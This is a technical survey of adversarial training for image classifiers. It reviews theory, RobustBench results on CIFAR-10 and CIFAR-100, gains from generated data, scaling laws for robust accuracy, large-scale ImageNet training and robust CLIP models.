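A classifier of unlimited complexity avoids the problems that Nakkiran described. Morris and colleagues proved that its decision boundary stays close to the Bayes-optimal one, within a distance of order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. Their result assumes that the two classes' densities are continuous and that the difference between them grows steadily with distance from the boundary, which rules out wide regions where both labels are almost equally likely.

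The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but does not limit the number of extra mistakes, which depends on how many inputs fall between the two boundaries. Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of extra mistakes should be small. The strip between smooth boundaries has a width of order ε, and the probabilities of the two labels within it also differ by order ε, so choosing the less probable label adds little error. Multiplying the width by this difference gives an extra standard error of order ε². This agrees with the exact calculations for Gaussian data by Dobriban and colleagues and by Javanmard and colleagues, in which the loss shrank faster than the budget.

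The theorem doesn't cover Tsipras and colleagues' task, because its strong feature has no continuous density. Adding a little Gaussian noise to that feature would give it one and hardly change the trade-off at a budget of 0.2. The two results would still be compatible, because a loss can be large at one budget and vanish at a much smaller one. The result by Morris and colleagues describes what happens as the budget shrinks towards zero, while the one by Tsipras and colleagues covers only budgets of at least 2η.

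Whether 8/255 is small depends on the constant that multiplies ε. Morris and colleagues show that, for smooth boundaries, this constant is the number of dimensions times a factor that depends on the data. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so ε times the dimension is about 96 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. Unless the data-dependent factor is below about a hundredth, the theorem does not limit where the robust boundary can be.

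Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. It guarantees the same closeness if the number of examples is at least of order ε^(−Cd), with C between 3/2 and 3. Even with C = 3/2, a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 dimensions would require a number of images almost 7,000 digits long. If the same formula held for data with an effective dimension of only 40, it would still require about 10^90 images. These amounts would guarantee success for a classifier with no built-in assumptions about images. A network designed for photographs may need far fewer, but theory doesn't yet provide a useful estimate of how many.

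## The benchmark record on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Theory can't settle how much accuracy developers can recover, so the best evidence comes from networks they have trained. RobustBench lists 98 networks, dated 2018 to 2024, built to resist changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value on CIFAR-10. Sorting the list by date instead of rank shows how standard and robust accuracy changed as data, networks and methods improved.

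### Six entries from 2018 to 2024

Six entries cover the main steps. Mądry and colleagues, and later Rice, Wong and Kolter, used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added real photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), as did Gowal and colleagues in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Wang, Pang and colleagues used computer-generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) also used such images, and relied on a scaling law to help plan their network.

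| Developers | Year | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 2020 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
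| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Between the first entry and the last, standard accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 29.7, so not every gain in robustness has to lower standard accuracy.

However, the joint rise in standard and robust accuracy depends on the extra training images. Among entries trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a 2024 network has the highest robust accuracy, at 58.09%, with a standard accuracy of 86.10%. Its robust accuracy is 14 points higher than that of Mądry's network, and its standard accuracy is one point lower.

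The trade-off also appears among networks of the same date and design. Two 28-layer networks from 2023 both used generated images. One has 93.69% standard and 63.89% robust accuracy, and the other has 92.44% and 67.31%.

Progress at the top of a leaderboard overstates progress in general, because researchers mostly submit networks that beat earlier ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages the standard accuracy of each year's CIFAR-10 entries. In 2018 the only entry was Mądry's network, at 87.14%. The average was 84.56% in 2020, 87.50% in 2022 and 93.16% in 2023, when all four new entries had trained on at least 10 million generated images.

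The benchmark also tests all these networks on the same 10,000 images, so some of the winning settings may suit those images in particular. At that test size, a standard accuracy near 94% has a margin of error of about half a point. Successive entries differ in several ways at once. Bartoldson's network has 94 layers, compared with 34 in Mądry's, is wider, and trained on thousands of times as many different images. The table alone can't show which of these changes raised standard accuracy.

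### What the extra images contribute

Gowal and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of data, because they submitted the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without extra photographs. This network has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Other papers used it with different training sets, including Rebuffi and colleagues' *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and Gowal and colleagues' *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

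| Extra images | Developers | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| photographs | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| photographs | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 1 million generated | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
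| 50 million generated | Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In the 2020 pair, the photographs raised standard accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Gowal and colleagues also submitted a pair for CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. According to RobustBench, the extra photographs raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. Standard accuracy rose more on the dataset with fewer images per class, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes much of the loss.

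#### Unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to their training data. They used robust self-training, in which an ordinary network predicts the labels of the added images, and beat the best earlier robust accuracies by more than five percentage points.

The guessed labels were nearly as useful as real ones, so adversarial training was short of images much more than of human labels. The house-number dataset SVHN comes with a large additional set of labelled training images. When Carmon and colleagues removed those labels and let a network guess them, robustness still improved by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the improvement with the true labels.

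#### Generated images

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. One trained on the CIFAR-10 training images can produce any number of similar images. Developers can label each one by generating it for a chosen class or by running an ordinary classifier on it. Adversarial training then uses the generated images like the real ones, attacking each one before the network learns from it.

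Better images seem to have mattered more than additional ones. Rebuffi's network and Gowal's 2021 network had almost the same standard accuracy, although Gowal's was trained on a hundred times as many generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues used half as many images as Gowal, from a newer diffusion model, and standard accuracy rose by 4.5 points. They also changed the training settings, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain. On CIFAR-100, their network reached 75.22% standard accuracy, against 63.56% for the best earlier network trained on generated images.

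*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal for a 28-layer network whose training data already included generated images. Standard accuracy rose from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

The leaderboard doesn't include an experiment that varies only the share of generated images, but Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran one. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. All the runs used the same settings, with images from the 50 million that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated. The robust accuracies are from a 40-step PGD attack, so they are probably a little higher than AutoAttack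 would give:

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Vision transformers overfit small datasets badly, so other networks would gain less than these 17 points of standard accuracy. But the result in the last row is remarkable for any design, because that network never trained on a real photograph and was as accurate on real test photographs as any of the others.

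The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, and its only other source of information was the assumptions about images built into its design. The photographs therefore contained enough information to train a network to over 94% standard accuracy and over 70% robust accuracy against this attack. Adversarial training on the photographs alone failed to use that information, and the part of the loss that resulted was avoidable.

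With this much data, putting more weight on robustness also stops increasing robust accuracy. When models were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, raising β, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness, had increased robust accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 with generated images, standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

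### Which ordinary network to compare with

How much accuracy robustness still costs depends heavily on the baseline. RobustBench's own ordinary network has 94.78% standard accuracy, only 1.1 points more than Bartoldson's. Bunzel collected other baselines from published papers and leaderboards for standard accuracy. The table compares them with Bartoldson's network on CIFAR-10 and with that of Wang, Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench has no ordinary network:

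| Baseline | CIFAR-10 | Gap | CIFAR-100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's ordinary network | 94.78% | 1.1 | – | – |
| Published figure for WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 2.3 | 80.75% | 5.5 |
| Median of standard leaderboard | 98.90% | 5.2 | 90.95% | 15.7 |
| Best of standard leaderboard | 99.50% | 5.8 | 96.08% | 20.9 |

The first two CIFAR-10 baselines are ordinary training runs of the same design, and their accuracies differ by 1.2 points. The gap between RobustBench's ordinary network and Bartoldson's is smaller, at 1.1 points, so it is not a precise measure of how much robustness reduces accuracy.

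The 1.1-point gap is probably also too small, given the size and extra data of Bartoldson's network. The 5.8-point gap is too large because it includes the benefit some of the best standard models got from first training on hundreds of millions of photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives the same 99.50% for models marked as using no extra data, but warns that the marking may be unreliable.

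Isolating the effect of robustness would require training Bartoldson's network without adversarial training on the same 300 million images. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for that design or for WideResNet-70-16. The available baselines suggest a remaining accuracy loss of a few points on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100. A developer who wants the most accurate classifier available faces the full gaps, whatever their cause.

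Closer comparisons are possible for older networks. Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for exactly the same design in 41 CIFAR-10 cases. The robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average, with losses from 2.2 to 15.8 points. In the ten such cases on CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14.0 points. These averages cover the whole history of the field, including many networks trained without extra images, so they are a poor guide to the smallest loss now achievable.

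Neither of RobustBench's CIFAR tables had an entry dated after 2024 when checked in April 2026, and Bunzel reported in July that the newest model anywhere on the benchmark was from 2024. Some later networks outperform the listed ones. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer has 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 10,000 passes through the training data. Their best CIFAR-100 network has 82.45% standard accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy.

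The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training in 2017. A robust network can therefore now label unaltered images more accurately than the ordinary network they used when they first showed how much accuracy was lost. Ordinary networks have also improved since then, so robust training may still reduce accuracy.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

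Two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench have more than 95% standard accuracy along with a robust accuracy near 70%, and both combine two networks. One network is accurate but easy to attack, and the other is robust. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each class:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

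Suppose α is 0.6 and an attacker with complete control over the accurate network makes it give a wrong class a probability of 1. This adds 0.4 to the wrong class in the average. The combination still gives the right answer if the robust network's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. On an unaltered image, the accurate network is usually right and confident, so the combination can be right even when the robust network gives a wrong class a slightly higher probability than the right one. The method works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack.

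*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) adds a third network that sets the weight α for each image. *MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no further training. It applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's outputs to widen the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, then mixes the two networks' outputs.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
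|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pang and colleagues (one network) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |

The robust part of both combinations is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images, like the network in the first row. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has standard accuracy almost eight points higher than that network's and robust accuracy less than one point lower. For adaptive smoothing, standard accuracy is ten points higher and robust accuracy is four points lower.

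Besides losing this robust accuracy, the developer gets a slower system that uses more memory, because every image has to pass through two large networks. A combination is also harder to test. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS had 70.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but 69.71% under an attack adapted to the combination.

An inherent loss of accuracy would have to apply to every possible rule for labelling images, including a combination of two networks. These entries therefore show that a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 is compatible with at least 95% standard accuracy. They provide little evidence about whether a single network can learn to be both accurate and robust.

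### Recent methods that use no extra images

Many researchers still train only on a dataset's original images, partly because this makes comparisons between methods fairer. Their recent results show how much of the accuracy loss better methods can remove without more data.

*Robust Alignment*, the 2026 paper by Wang, Ye and colleagues, has nothing to do with AI alignment in spite of its title. Its aim is to align a network's internal representations with its inputs. Let h(x) be the numbers in one layer of the network for image x, and let Δ be the change that an attack makes to the image. Robust alignment means that

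$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big)\qquad\text{for every }\mu\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Wang, Ye and colleagues want a network's representation of an image to change in proportion as the image is altered toward its attacked version, as long as the predicted label stays the same. When the image is a third of the way there, its representation should also have moved a third of the way. Usual adversarial training instead rewards the network for giving the same output throughout.

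No network satisfies the equation exactly, so the method encourages it indirectly. It makes two randomly altered copies of each training image, for example by shifting or mirroring it, then attacks both and blends them. The network's output for the blend should match its outputs for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. The method combines this with gentler attacks on images near the decision boundary.

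*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks of the same design, one on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones, each with its own learning rate and other settings. A third network holds a running average of their weights. After an initial period, the method periodically resets both networks to this average to keep them from drifting too far apart. Only the averaged network remains at the end, so the result is no larger than a single network of that design.

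Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, provide a direct before-and-after comparison. They start with a vision transformer that has already trained on ImageNet, so their results are not strictly free of extra data, but the adversarial training uses only CIFAR images. The table gives standard accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

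| Training | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as run by Wang, Ye and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 59.95% / 27.27% |
| Robust alignment | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.54% / 51.76% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| PGD, as run by Wang, Mo and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32% / 46.11% | 57.74% / 25.64% |
| Generalist++ | WideResNet-32-10 | 91.03% / 52.91% | 66.66% / 26.86% |
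| Before adversarial training, Wang, Ding and Wang | vision transformer | 96.26% / 0% | 86.10% / 0% |
| After PGD training, Wang, Ding and Wang | vision transformer | 85.04% / 41.16% | 64.14% / 22.58% |

Adversarial training lowered the vision transformer's standard accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Updating only the 5% of weights that matter most for robustness slightly improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered standard accuracy further, to 82.55%. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the trade-off. Wu and colleagues reached 94.35% standard and 71.31% robust accuracy with a vision transformer of about the same size, though they trained it for much longer, on 50 million generated images and with smaller patches.

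Robust alignment hardly changes standard accuracy on the WideResNet. The accuracy of 87.54% is still more than seven points below either baseline for that design, compared with a loss of 7.9 points for Mądry's wide network. On this measure, ordinary adversarial training without extra images has made almost no progress since 2017, although robust accuracy has improved.

*Generalist++* reduced the loss of standard accuracy. Its gain in robust accuracy looks larger than it is because the PGD network used for comparison is weak. Wang, Ye and colleagues got almost five points more robust accuracy from PGD training of a similar network. Compared with that network, *Generalist++* adds 3.5 points of standard accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is still about four or five points below that of ordinary networks of similar size.

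Developers can recover more standard accuracy if they accept less robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network against a range of budgets and includes many unaltered images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 94.19% standard accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at 8/255. RobustBench hasn't tested it, so the robust figure may be somewhat high. If it holds up, this network beats Mądry's by seven points on unaltered images and four under attack.

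Two other papers examine why adversarial training uses its images so poorly. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, consider classes that a network can recognize by either of two features. In each class, 60% of the images show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% only the second. Suppose a network has learned the first feature. In ordinary training, learning the second always helps, because the network can then classify the images that show only that feature. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is at first easy to attack, so learning it can add more errors on the images the network already handles than it removes on the others. In their example, learning the second feature raises the average error under attack by about 15 percentage points. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from learning it,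 and the network goes on misclassifying unaltered images that show only that feature. As a remedy, Zhou and Pei propose using the predictions of an ordinarily trained network to guide adversarial training.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that are hardest for networks. In adversarial training, a network starts to fit these images only after the first cut in the learning rate, just as its robust accuracy on test images begins to fall. They conclude that the network memorizes the hard images, and found that leaving such images out makes it more robust. This gives a more specific account of the robust overfitting that Rice, Wong and Kolter had described. It also suggests that hard images in a small dataset can limit adversarial training, in addition to the shortage of images.

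### Robustness to other attacks

All the robust accuracies so far are for ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255, and a network that resists these changes well can be less resistant to other attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues also tested their networks against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of about 0.5. The *Generalist++* network with 91.03% standard accuracy had 52.91% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 58.95% under the ℓ2 attack. When they replaced the training on unaltered images with training against ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy rose to 68.07% under ℓ2 attacks and hardly changed under ℓ∞ attacks, but standard accuracy fell to 88.10%. The ℓ∞ leaderboard does not measure ℓ2 robustness, so the drop of about three points in standard accuracy would make the new method look worse.

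On CIFAR-10, networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks lose more standard accuracy than networks trained only against ℓ2 attacks. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points for the ℓ∞ budget and 3.5 for the ℓ2 budget. Wang, Pang and colleagues used generated images to train a WideResNet-70-16 against each kind of attack, and standard accuracy was 93.25% for the ℓ∞ version and 95.54% for the ℓ2 version.

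## Scaling studies in vision

The leaderboard can't be used to separate the effects of model size, data and compute, but a few groups have deliberately varied these quantities. Such experiments take a lot of computation because adversarial training multiplies the arithmetic in every training step.

### The cost of one training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted this arithmetic for TRADES with a ten-step attack, which is now a common set-up. Their unit is the forward pass, in which the network computes its outputs for a batch of images. A normal backward pass costs about two units, so an ordinary training step costs three. A step of adversarial training costs 27:

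| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Outputs for the unaltered images, needed by the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Outputs for the unaltered and attacked images, needed by the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images | 4 |

Each step therefore takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The K + 1 rule given earlier would give eleven, but an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights, so its backward pass takes half the compute.

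### A scaling law for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use such laws to plan large runs. To find one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so more training data meant new images rather than repeats.

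They also varied image quality, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. One diffusion model had an FID of 1.82 with 20 denoising steps and 35.54 with five. The best of their seven generators had an FID of 1.65.

For a network with N parameters and D training images, the fitted law is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

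with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ϵ = 0.16. (This β is not the TRADES weight, and this ϵ is not the perturbation budget.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third, E′, is the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Because ϵ is positive, worse images raise this floor. Because ζ is negative, they also reduce the part of the loss that more images can remove.

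A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, which is about 1.26 − 0.75L. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack. With the published constants, the two formulas predict roughly the following:

| Network and training set | Image quality (FID) | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million images | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
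| Both 10 times larger | 1.65 | 0.66 | 76% |
| Both 100 times larger | 1.65 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Both unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Both unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

Compute grows with N times D, so each of the first two increases multiplies compute by 100. The first adds about five points of robust accuracy and the second about three. Perfect images would raise the ceiling by six points, more than the first increase adds.

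Within the range of the experiments, the law predicted the losses for two generators whose images had not been used to fit it. It also implied that the previous record holder, the 267-million-parameter network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, was too large for its training set. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69%. Its standard accuracy was about the same (93.11%, compared with 93.25%), and it takes less than a third as much compute to run. So some of the compute used for robustness was the result of poorly chosen model and dataset sizes.

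Far outside that range, the predictions are much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match people, even with unlimited real CIFAR-10 images. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Their best network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, used a little over 10²¹ operations. The curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so a small change in the target greatly changes the estimate. Going from 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations raises the predicted accuracy by less than one point under the published constants. The ceiling also depends on the formula. An alternative formula that fits the worst images better has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% robust accuracy, instead of 0.48.

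The law also covers only one family of networks. The largest vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues beats Bartoldson's best network on both measures. Their runs show the effects of size and training time separately:

| Network | Passes through the data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
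| ViT-L (larger) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Standard and robust accuracy both rise in every row, so at this scale developers don't have to choose between them. But the larger network trains at less than a third of the speed, and the last run involves five times as much training as the first. The last run therefore took about 16 times as much computing time as the first, and it raised standard accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.7.

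Bartoldson's law doesn't predict standard accuracy, which is its main gap for studying the robustness–accuracy trade-off. It describes the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. Standard accuracy seems to improve slowly in the networks trained using the law. Between the network with 79 million parameters and the best one, with 366 million, it rose by 0.6 points, while robust accuracy rose by 2.1.

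Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 might also be specific to the benchmark. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether huge synthetic training sets inflate robustness scores by closely resembling the test images. This is a reasonable worry because the generators in these studies learned from CIFAR-10's own training images.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

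A ceiling below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to label correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the second explanation using the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

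The three people labelled about 64% of these attacked images correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

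The study's 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the test set. This is separate from the figure of roughly 10%, which is the average error of the three people. Their accuracy over the whole set is 90.46% if they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, which nobody tested. When the team left out the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

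The human figure is very close to the scaling law's 90% ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. The agreement is suggestive but could be partly luck. The ceiling moves by three points depending on the choice of formula, and the human figure comes from three researchers looking at attacks on one network. Attacks on another network would produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks fooled people more easily when the target was a robust network, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

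Still, this is the most direct evidence that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images. The problem mostly concerns robust accuracy, but it could also affect standard accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that the weaker attack used in training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training rewards the network for calling that picture a horse. If this happens often, the network would learn a slightly wrong boundary between the two classes, and neither a larger network nor more images would correct it. Their evidence is preliminary, and they don't estimate how common such training images are.

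### A billion parameters and a billion images

ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters, and most were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled up to about a billion parameters and a billion images with a method they call AdvXL.

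They reduced the compute needed by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. Shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels on a side cut the compute to a quarter and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. Using one attack step instead of three in this stage halved its compute again without lowering either accuracy. A short final stage used full-size images and a three-step attack. Without it, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. Training the largest network on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

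Photographs from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL adapts the training method of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the sentence describes the picture. AdvXL takes a text encoder that is already trained, keeps it fixed, and trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to its caption.

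The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, LAION-400M has 400 million and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion.

| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
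| ViT-L | none | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | none | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L, trained longer | ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H, trained longer | ImageNet-21K | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L, trained longer | LAION-400M | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H, trained longer | DataComp-1B | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More data raised both standard and robust accuracy even with the same network and compute, as the two ViT-L runs at 1.7 show. Enlarging the network without adding data helped less. On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. On ImageNet-21K, the same change raised both by about two points. This fits the evidence from CIFAR-10 that adversarial training is limited by a shortage of images.

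After some further training on larger images, the biggest AdvXL network, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier network, trained with about a fifteenth of the compute, had 78.9% and 59.6%. The AdvXL network also resisted attacks it was not trained against. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with at most 56.2% for earlier networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

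Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later used generated images to reach 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Earlier attempts to use such images on ImageNet had brought only limited gains. Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, so they also had to change the training procedure. Their result suggests that synthetic data can bring some of the robustness gains on large photographs that it brought on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy alone doesn't show how accuracy on unaltered images changed.

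AdvXL's standard accuracies have no proper control, because Wang, Li and colleagues didn't train the same transformers on the same images without an attack. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 73.4% to 83.3% was accuracy regained after being lost to adversarial training, and how much was a gain that any network would make from a billion images. The biggest AdvXL network beats Xie and Yuille's 152-layer network, which reached 78.9% with ordinary training in 2019, by five points, but the AdvXL network is a newer design and saw about a thousand times as many different images. The ViT-H version reached the same 83.9% as the biggest network with about 40% less compute, so standard accuracy had also stopped rising.

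Scale without adversarial training doesn't produce this kind of robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Robustness to random changes, masks, image corruptions and changes of style grew only with the logarithm of dataset size and model size. Those changes are much easier to resist than PGD attacks.

### Making a model robust from the start or afterwards

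Because large-scale adversarial training takes so much compute, many developers prefer to make a finished model robust with a short extra stage of training. TeCoA and FARE are two ways of doing this for OpenAI's CLIP using attacked ImageNet photographs. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match each attacked photograph to the text for its class. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to produce nearly the same output for an attacked photograph as the original encoder produced for the unaltered one.

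Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared these methods with ΔCLIP, a model they trained adversarially from the start. Training used about 5.8 billion image samples from DataComp-1B, most of them at low resolution, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

A CLIP model can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, by comparing the image with a short text for each class and picking the closest. The table gives accuracies on this kind of test. The TeCoA and FARE versions are those trained with a budget of 4/255, the same budget as the attack. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, Cars requires distinguishing between models of car, and EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

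| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A | Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 61.4% |
| OpenCLIP (ordinary training, other data) | 72.8% | – | 46.5% | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 37.8% | 22.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 63.8% | 18.2% |
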